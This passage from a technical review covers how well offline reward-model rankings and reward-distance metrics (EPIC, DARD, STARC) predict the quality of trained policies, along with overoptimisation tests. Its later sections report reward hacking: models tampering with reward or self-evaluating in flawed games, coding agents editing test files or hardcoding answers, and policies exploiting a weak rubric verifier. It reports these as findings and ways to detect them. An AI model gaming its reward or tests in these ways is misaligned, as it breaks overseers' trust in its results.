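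PPO training takes far more compute, so the team ran it with only 17 reward models. Nine were strong models built from the Tulu family, like the policy, and trained on prompts similar to those used in PPO. Three came from the same family but scored badly because the team had deliberately trained them on reversed preferences. The other five did not match the training setup. Three started from a different version of Llama, and two were trained only on a different preference dataset.

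| Strong reward model | Benchmark score | Best-of-N result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| 2 | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 3 | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| 5 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| 6 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| 7 | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| 8 | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 9 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

For best-of-N, 26 pairs are concordant and 9 are discordant, with one tie on the benchmark. For PPO, 13 are concordant and 22 are discordant. The next table gives tau-b for the nine and for larger groups.

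| Reward models included | n | Tau-b, best-of-N | Tau-b, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong | 9 | 0.48 (p = 0.09) | −0.25 (p = 0.41) |
| Adding three weak | 12 | 0.69 (p < 0.01) | 0.32 (p = 0.17) |
| Adding five mismatched | 17 | 0.66 (p < 0.001) | −0.12 (p = 0.54) |

Among the strong reward models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The best-of-N correlation depends heavily on the ninth model, which has the lowest benchmark score and the lowest result. Without that model, the best-of-N tau-b drops to 0.33, while the PPO correlation stays at −0.25.

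Adding the three weak models turns the PPO correlation positive but adds no information about the original nine. All three led to worse policies than any of the nine did, which adds 27 concordant pairs. This is restriction of range in reverse, and it means the benchmark can detect a really bad reward model, though these results give no sign that it can distinguish between good ones.

Choosing between the nine would not have mattered much anyway. Their PPO results lie between 59.5 and 60.7, compared with 54.1 before training, and the top scorer on the benchmark finished 0.9 points below the best result. Some of these differences are probably noise. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several training runs for each reward model, which would also hide any collapse late in training. A designer without a trusted score for choosing checkpoints might see larger differences.

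Choosing the top-ranked model was a worse mistake among the mismatched reward models. The top scorer on the benchmark, at 72.6, also gave the best result of all 17 in best-of-N. But with PPO it produced a policy scoring 54.5, which is 6.2 points below the best and hardly better than no training. Malik and colleagues still found a gap when they varied the strength of the penalty for leaving the original policy. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

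Even best-of-N results, which come from actually selecting outputs with the reward model, did not help predict PPO results among the nine strong reward models. Of the 36 pairs of models, 18 are in the same order under both methods and 18 are in opposite orders, so Kendall's tau is 0.

### Six reward models

Ma and colleagues also trained a small language model with PPO on each of the six reward models from their best-of-N comparison. Another language model judged the responses from both methods against each user's stated criteria. Spearman's rho between the reward models' benchmark accuracy and these judgments was 0.37 for PPO and 0.26 for best-of-N.

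With six items and no ties, rho can only be a multiple of 1/35, and the unrounded values, 0.2571 and 0.3714, are 9/35 and 13/35. Counting the 720 possible orders gives p-values of 0.66 and 0.50. Significance would have required a rho of at least 0.89. The 95% interval for the PPO result runs from about −0.65 to 0.92.

Six reward models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' claim that these correlations are strong evidence that their benchmark predicts results. They note that two older benchmarks had lower correlations (0.09 each in best-of-N, and 0.03 and 0.14 with PPO), but differences of this size could easily be due to chance in such a small sample.

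They also defend the rankings with confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy. These are narrow, about ±3 percentage points, because each model judged between 767 and 1,074 pairs of responses in each domain. But the intervals only reflect how precisely the study measured each accuracy. The evidence on whether accuracy predicts results after training still comes from only six reward models, and judging more pairs would not change that.

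### Two judges with the same accuracy

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. They tested the models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, on three benchmarks and then used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
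| Accuracy, PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Right choice for a wrong reason, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Right choice for a wrong reason, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Right choice for a wrong reason, PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |
| Policy after training | improved | collapsed |

The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs. With RRM-32B, however, the policy's average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks fell sharply.

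Lai and colleagues argue that good ranking can still lead to poor results after training when a reward model ranks replies correctly for the wrong reasons. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly, and the reward model correctly scores a sympathetic reply above a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. The choice counts as correct on a benchmark, but during training the policy can learn to add bullet points to everything.

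Two reward models with equal accuracy but different results disprove the claim that equal accuracy guarantees equal results. This comparison doesn't establish why the results differ, because the models differ in size and training as well as in what they base their scores on.

A better test is to train reward models to give sound reasons. Lai and colleagues did this with Qwen3 models and compared them with versions rewarded only for the right choice. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the share of right choices with wrong reasons on HelpSteer3 fell from 46.9% to 29.2%. They also report consistent gains in the policies trained with the new reward models. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose too, from 88.1% to 92.0%, so better reasons may not fully explain the policies' gains.

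One weakness in how reasons were measured is that Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched them. Gemini-3-Pro also scored best by a wide margin, with only 1.7% wrong reasons on RewardBench 2. Lai and colleagues compared its judgements with those of human annotators, but a model might still favour reasoning that resembles its own.

### Errors that do no harm

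Accuracy and Kendall's tau treat every discordant pair as equally bad. A small calculation shows why training does not. Suppose a policy chooses among a few responses, and response i has an adjustable number θᵢ, so that its probability πᵢ is proportional to e^θᵢ. The average reward is J = Σ πⱼrⱼ. Raising θᵢ increases πᵢ and lowers the other probabilities in proportion, which gives

∂J/∂θᵢ = πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄),

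where r̄ is the current average reward. A small step of policy-gradient training changes each θᵢ by an amount proportional to this. How hard training pushes a response therefore depends on how often the policy already writes it, as well as on its reward.

Suppose 10% of the answers are excellent, 40% mediocre and 50% poor. Two proxies each put one of the three pairs of quality levels in the wrong order.

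| Reward | Excellent | Mediocre | Poor | Tau | First push on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True objective | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.058, 0.152, −0.210 |
| Proxy A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.085, −0.060, −0.025 |
| Proxy B | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.032, 0.208, −0.240 |

Training on the true objective reinforces the mediocre answers more than the excellent ones because mediocre answers are four times as common. They soon replace the poor answers and make up about four fifths of the total. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so the excellent answers score only slightly above average and become more common very slowly.

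Proxy A undervalues the mediocre answers, so the policy never gets stuck on them. In a numerical simulation of these updates, the share of excellent answers reaches 90% in less than a quarter of the time it takes with the true objective. Early in training, however, the policy trained on the true objective is better because it replaces poor answers with mediocre ones sooner.

Proxy B has the same tau as proxy A but leads to a policy that gives only mediocre answers, and further training will not correct this. Weighted tau, with weights from the proxy's ranking, is 0.49 for proxy A and 0.15 for proxy B.

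Other errors make almost no difference. If the policy produces a response once in a million samples, a wrong score for it has almost no effect on the first training steps. In best-of-N, the order of the responses below the proxy's highest-scoring one doesn't change the outcome.

Overrating a rare response matters little at first, but training reinforces the response more strongly as it becomes more common, so the same error can lead to reward hacking if training runs longer. The calculation also gives every response its own θ, whereas a real language model uses the same parameters for all of them, so a wrong score for one response can change how the model writes many others.

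The gaps between scores also affect training. A reward model that gave the three kinds of answer 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500 would have a tau of 1, but the gaps are so small that training would barely change the policy unless the algorithm rescaled the rewards. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Razin and colleagues, which found that both the accuracy of a reward model and the variance of its scores affect training. Best-of-N is unaffected because it uses only the order of the scores.

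This doesn't make a low tau desirable, because a designer usually can't tell helpful errors from harmful ones without knowing the true rewards and how training will go. But it does mean that even a perfectly measured accuracy would leave much of the training result unexplained.

### The evidence by number of reward models

The table compares the correlations, using only the nine strong reward models from Malik and colleagues. Each reward model counts as one independent item in the intervals.

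| Study | n | Use of the reward models | Correlation with the result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-N | tau 0.66 | 0.25 to 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 9 | Best-of-N | tau-b 0.48 | −0.06 to 0.80 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-N | tau 0.20 | −0.61 to 0.81 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | tau-b 0.54 | 0.02 to 0.83 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | tau 0.47 | −0.02 to 0.77 |
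| Malik and colleagues | 9 | PPO | tau-b −0.25 | −0.69 to 0.31 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | rho 0.37 | −0.65 to 0.92 |

All three best-of-N correlations are positive. Pooling them, with each study weighted by n − 4 on the transformed scale, gives a rough tau of 0.53, with an interval of 0.23 to 0.74. Together with the results for 113 reward models in Malik and colleagues' larger test, this is good evidence that offline ranking predicts best-of-N results. This is also expected in theory, because best-of-N only selects from responses that the original policy already generates. Choosing the best of 16 gives a KL divergence of only 1.8 from that policy, according to a formula that Wen and colleagues use.

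For PPO, pooling the two values of tau in the same way gives 0.16, with an interval of −0.23 to 0.50, which is compatible with either no relationship or a moderately useful one. The two experiments also differ so much that their average may not describe either. The random error in Wen and colleagues' reward models ranged from small to large, while Malik and colleagues' nine models were all good enough to train with.

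The studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. Accuracy predicted training results when the reward models differed widely in quality. In Malik and colleagues' study, among the reward models that matched the policy, the three deliberately bad ones led to the worst policies. A designer can reasonably use an offline ranking to discard candidates near the bottom. But these studies give no good reason to expect that the top candidate among several that score well will train the best policy, and the mismatched reward models and RRM-32B show that it can train a very poor one.

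Settling the question for strong candidates would take larger experiments. Detecting an underlying tau of 0.3 with 80% power requires about 40 reward models, each used to train a policy, but the largest PPO comparison here had 17.

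## Comparing reward functions directly by distance

If the true objective is a formula or program, a designer can compare it with a proxy without ranking any behaviour. The comparison uses *transitions*, single steps in which an agent in state s takes action a and arrives in state s′. Both reward functions assign a number to each transition, and the method combines the differences between these numbers into one distance.

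Scaling and potential-based shaping change a reward function's values without changing which policies are best, so distance methods first remove both effects. *Canonicalisation* converts a reward function into a standard form shared by all its shaped versions. *Normalisation* then removes the scale, and the last step measures the distance between the resulting functions.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give two reasons for preferring direct comparison to training a policy on the proxy. Training can fail even when the reward is good, and it can succeed when the reward is bad. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the proxy ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and appears well trained. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

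### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues call their method *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC). Its canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn independently. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving the new state, subtracts the average reward for leaving the old one, and subtracts a constant. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) to a transition's reward, but it also lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by Φ(s′), so the second term cancels the addition. The third term cancels −Φ(s) in the same way.

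EPIC then calculates Pearson's r between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the *coverage distribution*, and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − r)/2)

The distance is 0 when r is 1, 0.71 when r is 0, and 1 when r is −1. Pearson's r does not depend on the scale of the rewards, so they need no separate normalisation.

In one example, an agent in state X or Y either stays or moves to the other state at each step. The original reward is 8 for moving from X to Y and 0 otherwise. The shaped version uses γ = 0.5 and potentials of 0 for X and −8 for Y.

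| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → X | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| X → Y | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Y → X | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Y → Y | 0 | 4 | −1 |

For the original reward, the average for leaving X is 4, the average for leaving Y is 0, and the overall average is 2. The canonical reward for X → Y is therefore 8 + 0.5 × 0 − 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3. For the shaped reward, the three averages are 2, 6 and 4, and the same transition gives 4 + 0.5 × 6 − 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 3.

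The raw rewards have a correlation of exactly 0, which corresponds to a distance of 0.71, but their EPIC distance is 0. A reward function that gives 8 for staying in Y has canonical values of −1, 1, −5 and 5, and its EPIC distance from the original reward function is 0.75.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from optimising the proxy instead of the true reward R is at most

16K × ‖R‖₂ × D / (1 − γ).

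Here ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true rewards. K is large if either reward's best policy often makes transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. The bound holds even in environments the designer has never seen, as long as the coverage distribution includes the transitions the two policies make there.

The bound is also very loose. If every true reward is 1 or −1, no policy can have a regret above 2/(1 − γ), and ‖R‖₂ is at least 1. The bound then adds information only if D is below 1/(8K). K is at least 1, so r must exceed 0.97 even with ideal coverage. With K = 10, r must exceed 0.9997.

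### A reward that is wrong in one place

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on five rewards for a simulated maze. They learned four of them: one from reward labels, one from preferences between trajectories, and two by *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. They designed the fifth, Mirage, to make EPIC fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the real goal.

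The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward, calculated on transitions from random behaviour and from a mixture of random and expert behaviour. The return columns give a simpler baseline, the same Pearson distance calculated on the returns of whole trajectories.

| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, mixed | Returns, random | Returns, mixed | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
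| Reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.002 | −5.5 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.020 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | 0.549 | 0.240 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | 0.035 | 0.166 | −30.4 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | 0.803 | 0.964 | −30.7 |

With random coverage, Mirage has the smallest EPIC distance of the five, because random behaviour seldom reaches the remote spot. A designer who chose the reward with the smallest distance would get a policy almost as bad as the worst. Mixed coverage exposes the problem because the agent gets around the wall more often and then wanders. A ranking of trajectories that leaves out the exploit has the same weakness, and Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that it affects any black-box test.

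Kendall's tau between the EPIC distances (smallest first) and the training results is 0.4 with random coverage and 0.8 with mixed coverage. For the return-based distance, it is 0.8 with both. Five rewards are too few to separate the methods, but these results don't suggest that EPIC orders candidates better than a correlation of returns does. EPIC's clear advantage is with shaped rewards and varied starting states. In a simpler task, the return-based distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56, while the EPIC distance was close to 0, as it should be.

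### DARD and impossible transitions

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so its averages include transitions that can never happen, such as a household robot jumping across a room in one step. A formula may still give sensible values for these, but a learned reward model has never seen anything like them. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore use a model of the environment to choose the next states. Their *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* (DARD) has the canonical form

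C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S″)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a state that the agent could reach from s in one step, and S″ is one that it could reach from s′. The last term can still pair states with no transition between them, but they are at least close together. DARD then uses the same Pearson distance as EPIC.

Wulfe and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a reward that matched a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and was random noise on impossible ones. In a navigation task with random coverage, this reward's distance from the true reward was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. Agents trained on it did at least as well as those trained on the true reward.

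The comparison of learned rewards in Reacher, a simulated robot arm, matters more to a designer. Training on a reward learned from labels gave a true return of 82, compared with 33 for one learned from preferences. With random coverage, EPIC placed the worse reward closer to the true reward (0.165, against 0.182 for the better one). DARD ranked them correctly (0.064 for the worse and 0.050 for the better), but the gap was too small to indicate how much the returns would differ. With expert coverage, the better reward's DARD distance rose to 0.184, so a cut-off chosen for one coverage distribution would not suit another.

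DARD needs a model of the environment that stays accurate after deployment. Wulfe and colleagues also advise against using it when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as when a robot moves in tiny steps and its reward is its distance from the goal. The differences DARD measures are then so small that noise in the reward model can exceed them.

### STARC and its two bounds

Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances called *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics, which also ignore differences in how reward is divided among an action's possible next states, as long as the expected reward is the same. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 for reaching them have the same expected value as rewards of 2 and 2, so every policy has the same value under both. EPIC and DARD can treat these as different rewards.

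One way to canonicalise is *value-adjusted levelling* (VAL):

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

Here S′ is the state that follows from s and a, and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. In the X and Y example, VAL with random moves gives the same canonical values as EPIC. The designer then divides each canonical reward by its overall size, for example the square root of the sum of its squared values, and measures the distance between the two results. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards order all policies identically.

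Let J be a policy's true return, and take any two policies π₁ and π₂ for which the proxy rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Then for any STARC distance d,

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × d × (highest J − lowest J).

There is also always such a pair with a loss of at least L × d × (highest J − lowest J). U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment and the version of the metric but not on the rewards. The worst-case regret is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. EPIC has neither bound in this form, because its bound depends on the size of the rewards, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies have nearly the same return.

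Whenever the loss is positive, the two policies are either discordant or tied under the proxy. Kendall's tau counts the discordant pairs in a sample, whereas a STARC distance bounds the loss for the worst pair among all possible policies. The theorems show only that U and L exist, so a distance of 0.2 can't be converted directly into a percentage of lost return.

A worst-case limit also doesn't determine the actual result. Skalse and colleagues show that every STARC distance matches, to within constant factors, the angle between two rewards in the geometry of Goodhart's law. In the earlier work-and-display example, two proxies at angles just below and just above 37° are therefore almost equally distant from the true reward, but they lead to opposite policies.

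### The test on 49,152 pairs

To compare the methods, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and four actions. For each pair of random rewards, they calculated the distance between the two and the regret from optimising one instead of the other. They tried 223 combinations of canonicalisation, normalisation and distance. The table gives the correlation with regret for the combination that uses the ordinary (L2) norm throughout, as the original EPIC and DARD do, and for the best combination.

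| Canonicalisation | Ordinary norm | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 |

The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a variant that is not strictly a STARC metric because it does not average over next states. With the best choice of norm, DARD is only 0.012 below STARC, so much of the gap between the original versions comes from the norm. STARC's stronger advantage is that it is less sensitive to the choice of norm. With normalisation, its correlation never fell below 0.70, while EPIC's dropped to 0.05 with an unsuitable pair of norms. Without normalisation, no VAL version exceeded 0.18.

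The 49,152 pairs come from 192 environments, each with 16 pairs of random rewards and 16 intermediate steps between the two rewards of each pair. Even if each environment counted as one item, the correlation of 0.873 would have a 95% interval of about 0.83 to 0.90, so sampling error is a minor concern compared with the use of artificial rewards. Skalse and colleagues added the intermediate steps because random rewards are nearly all unrelated, so the tested pairs range widely, from almost identical to unrelated. A designer choosing among several plausible proxies would probably see a weaker correlation.

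They also estimated STARC distances by sampling in Reacher, which has continuous states. The estimates put four altered rewards in the expected order, but the estimated distance to a shaped version of the true reward was 0.90 instead of 0. The estimate for the reversed reward was 1.71. At least in this test, the estimates were usable for ranking candidates but not for deciding whether any was close enough to the true reward.

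### When few transitions are available

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) examines how to compare rewards when the designer has only a small sample of transitions. A 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. EPIC's averages assume nearly all the pairs are available.

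One simulation applied random shaping to a constant reward in an environment with eight states. The canonical value of a given transition should be the same every time. EPIC's values had a standard deviation of 0 with all transitions available, 2.84 with about a third missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing. DARD's values were more stable.

Their *Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance* (SRRD) adds further averages to the canonical form, chosen to cancel shaping using mostly the transitions in the sample. They compared it with EPIC and DARD in domains ranging from gridworlds to StarCraft II and medical records. Under SRRD, rewards inferred from the same agent were more alike, and those from different agents less alike, than under the older methods. This is good evidence that SRRD identifies similar behaviour in sparse data, but less direct evidence about regret, although SRRD does give an upper bound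 on regret.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also object that STARC's value functions require much of the computation that direct comparison was supposed to avoid. In a large environment, estimating V means training a neural network, though only to evaluate one fixed policy rather than to find the best one.

### Distances or Kendall's tau

A simulator can supply thousands of transitions for estimating a distance, while an expert can rank only a dozen trajectories. But this advantage comes from having the true reward as a function, which the designer could also use to calculate the true returns of thousands of trajectories and get a very precise tau. Distances also provide a way to handle shaping when items start in different states, and in some cases a bound on regret. If each transition requires a slow experiment or a real robot, distances lose their advantage in sample size.

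*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, considers distances especially suitable for offline evaluation when a dataset contains the true rewards. Gleave and colleagues concede that such a comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks. An expert who prefers one landing to another has not assigned a reward to any step, so there are no rewards to canonicalise. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient can use that preference directly.

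A designer could train a reward model on human preferences and measure distances to that model instead of to the true reward. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so a candidate's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the model plus the model's distance from the true reward. With only human preferences, that second distance is unknown, and a model trained on a dozen rankings could be far off. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models by distance and placing more trust in large groups, since several methods arrived at a similar answer. This agreement is weak evidence if the models learned from the same data and share its errors.

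Distances between candidates have a simpler use that doesn't require the true reward. Two candidates at distance 0 differ only in scale and shaping, even if they look unrelated, so only one of them needs testing against the expert's ranking. If 20 candidates contain only six distinct rewards, the Bonferroni limit rises from 0.0025 to 0.0083, and a good candidate is more likely to pass with the same 12 trajectories.

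## Testing a candidate by optimising it

Rank correlations and reward distances are both computed on behaviour already collected, which may leave out cases where the proxy is wrong, as it did for the Mirage reward. Optimisation tends to lead to such cases, so a designer can look for them by optimising the proxy a little and measuring the true objective on the result.

### Best-of-N at rising N

The version that takes the least compute requires no training. The designer samples a pool of responses to each prompt from the unchanged language model and scores each one with the proxy. The designer then calculates the average true score of the response with the highest proxy score among N responses, for increasing values of N.

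A single draw of N responses gives a noisy answer, so researchers average over every subset of N responses in the pool. Suppose a pool of five responses has true scores of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 1, listed from lowest to highest proxy score. For N = 2, the pool contains ten pairs. The last response has the higher proxy score in four of them, the fourth in three, the third in two and the second in one, so the average true score of the selected response is (4 × 1 + 3 × 6 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 2)/10 = 3.2.

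| N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true score of the pick | 2.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Kendall's tau is 0.40 for this pool, and the true score peaks at N = 2. Light selection mostly removes the poor responses at the bottom, while heavy selection nearly always picks the overrated one at the top.

The usual measure of how hard best-of-N optimises is the KL divergence from the original policy, log N − (N − 1)/N, with natural logarithms. To derive it, let u be the share of the original policy's responses that score below a given response. Best-of-N makes that response Nuᴺ⁻¹ times as likely, because any of the N draws could produce it and the other N − 1 must all score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u, and that average is −1/N. The divergence grows slowly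 with N, from 5.9 at N = 1,000 to 10.0 at N = 60,000.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this method to measure how the true score rises and falls. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the true objective and labelled pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels and used them as proxies. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in true score closely followed

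gain = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. They chose this formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). The next table shows the curve for α = 1 and β = 0.25, with the gain in standard deviations of the true score.

| N | 1 | 16 | 148 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0 | 1.35 | 2.00 | 2.43 | 3.16 |
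| Gain in true score | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

The peak is so flat that a small test can easily miss it. The sample size is the number of prompts, not the number of responses. If the difference in true score between two picks for the same prompt has a standard deviation of 1, 128 prompts give a standard error of 0.09. That is small enough to detect the fall from the peak to N = 60,000, but not the fall of 0.05 between N = 148 and N = 1,000. A designer who stops at N = 16 would see no fall, because the true score is still rising there.

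In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Their experiment used 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each. The highest true score grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, but a linear relationship with M fitted badly. In their theoretical model, the useful divergence lies between bounds that grow with log √M and log M, so a proxy trained on 100 times as many comparisons could support an N about 10 to 100 times as large.

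Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons give similar true scores at N = 1,000, regardless of their size and amount of training data. This would support offline screening, but their proxies were all trained on the same kind of data. Reward models from different sources can differ more, as the two equally accurate judges in Lai and colleagues' study did.

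In the same experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so the divergence at which best-of-N peaks is not a safe limit for training. A falling best-of-N curve is still a good reason to distrust a proxy, but a curve that keeps rising is much weaker evidence in its favour, especially since best-of-N results did not predict PPO results among the nine strong reward models that Malik and colleagues tested.

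### Small and short training runs

A trial run covers some of what best-of-N misses. The designer trains a small policy on the proxy, or a full-sized one for a short time, and measures the true objective at regular checkpoints.

A trial can miss hacking that begins only in a more capable policy. In the COVID simulation of Pan and colleagues, one proxy rewarded public health and the economy but left out political cost. A larger network learned to impose restrictions before visible signs of infection. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so it scored well on the proxy, but early restrictions are unpopular and the true reward fell. A smaller network acted later and did better on the true objective, so the proxy would have passed a trial with that network. Across the paper's experiments, the networks differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on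 the environment, and the falls in true reward were often sudden.

Language models may be more predictable in this respect. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and the true score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. But they compared only two sizes, a factor of five apart, and both models could already write fluent answers. It seems reasonable to run a trial on a model one fifth the size of the final one, but a trial at one thousandth the size could easily miss problems that would appear in the final model.

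Small models can also make a proxy look worse than it is. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that, under DPO and similar methods, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. If a small trial produces long-winded answers, the designer should repeat the trial with a larger model before rejecting the proxy.

The trial also needs the same loopholes as the real training environment. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate flaws, including one that lets models tamper with their reward and one that lets them evaluate themselves. Models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. A designer who removes such flaws to simplify a trial would not see this behaviour.

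Someone still has to recognise hacking when it happens. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems they could cheat on by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test files. A language model that judged the agents' work detected clear cases very well, and extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly. A designer could use such a judge to check every trial run and have a person review the ambiguous cases.

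### The gap between the proxy and a stronger reference

When people cannot score every checkpoint, a more expensive automatic judge can stand in for the true objective. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues did this for answers to medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Each question had a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria such as mentioning a particular side effect. During training, a language model called the verifier marked which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria marked as met. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers, but its marks did not affect training.

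On ordinary answers to medical questions, a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria. A stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%, so both might have passed a static test.

The *exploitation rate* measures hacking as the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. A criterion is newly credited if the verifier began crediting it since the previous checkpoint. If a policy gained ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejected four, the rate would be 40%.

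| Verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, this policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger verifier was still improving at the end. With the weak verifier on medical questions, exploitation rose by nearly the same amount in policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. This is further evidence that trials can transfer between language models of moderately different sizes.

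Each configuration had only one training run, so the exact percentages may not repeat. The panel also needs at least 900 calls at every checkpoint, because three judges each assess answers to 300 questions. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal that takes less computation. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measure how much less likely it is to write the same answers when given only the question. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without being given it. With the weak verifier, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training. In all four main runs, the signal's best value came within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so a designer could use the signal to decide roughly when to stop.

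A stronger reference cannot reveal a fault that it shares with the proxy. With the stronger verifier on medical questions, training reward and panel score rose together. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4% when it compared them without the rubric. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. The designer should therefore have some checkpoints judged without the rubric, preferably by people.

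### Stress tests of the evaluator

An evaluator stress test changes an output in a known way and checks whether the proxy's score changes as it should. Adding bullet points to an answer without changing its content should barely affect the score, while replacing a correct dose with a dangerous one should lower it a lot. If the bullet points add 0.3 and the dangerous dose subtracts only 0.2, a policy can score higher with a bulleted answer that gives the dangerous dose than with a plain answer that gives the correct one.

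Twenty different answers, each edited once, are enough to detect a strong bias. If a harmless edit raised and lowered scores equally often, it would raise 15 or more of the 20 scores only about 2% of the time. Someone also has to check that the edits are harmless, since bullet points can make a long list easier to read.

The failures that Mahmoud and colleagues found suggest which edits to try. In 36% of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, the answer supplied only some of the required elements. In 35%, the verifier credited something that the answer had not stated, and in 29% it accepted a loosely related claim. The proportions were similar for the weak and strong verifiers. A designer could take answers that fully meet a criterion, delete one required element from each, and count how often the verifier still gives credit.

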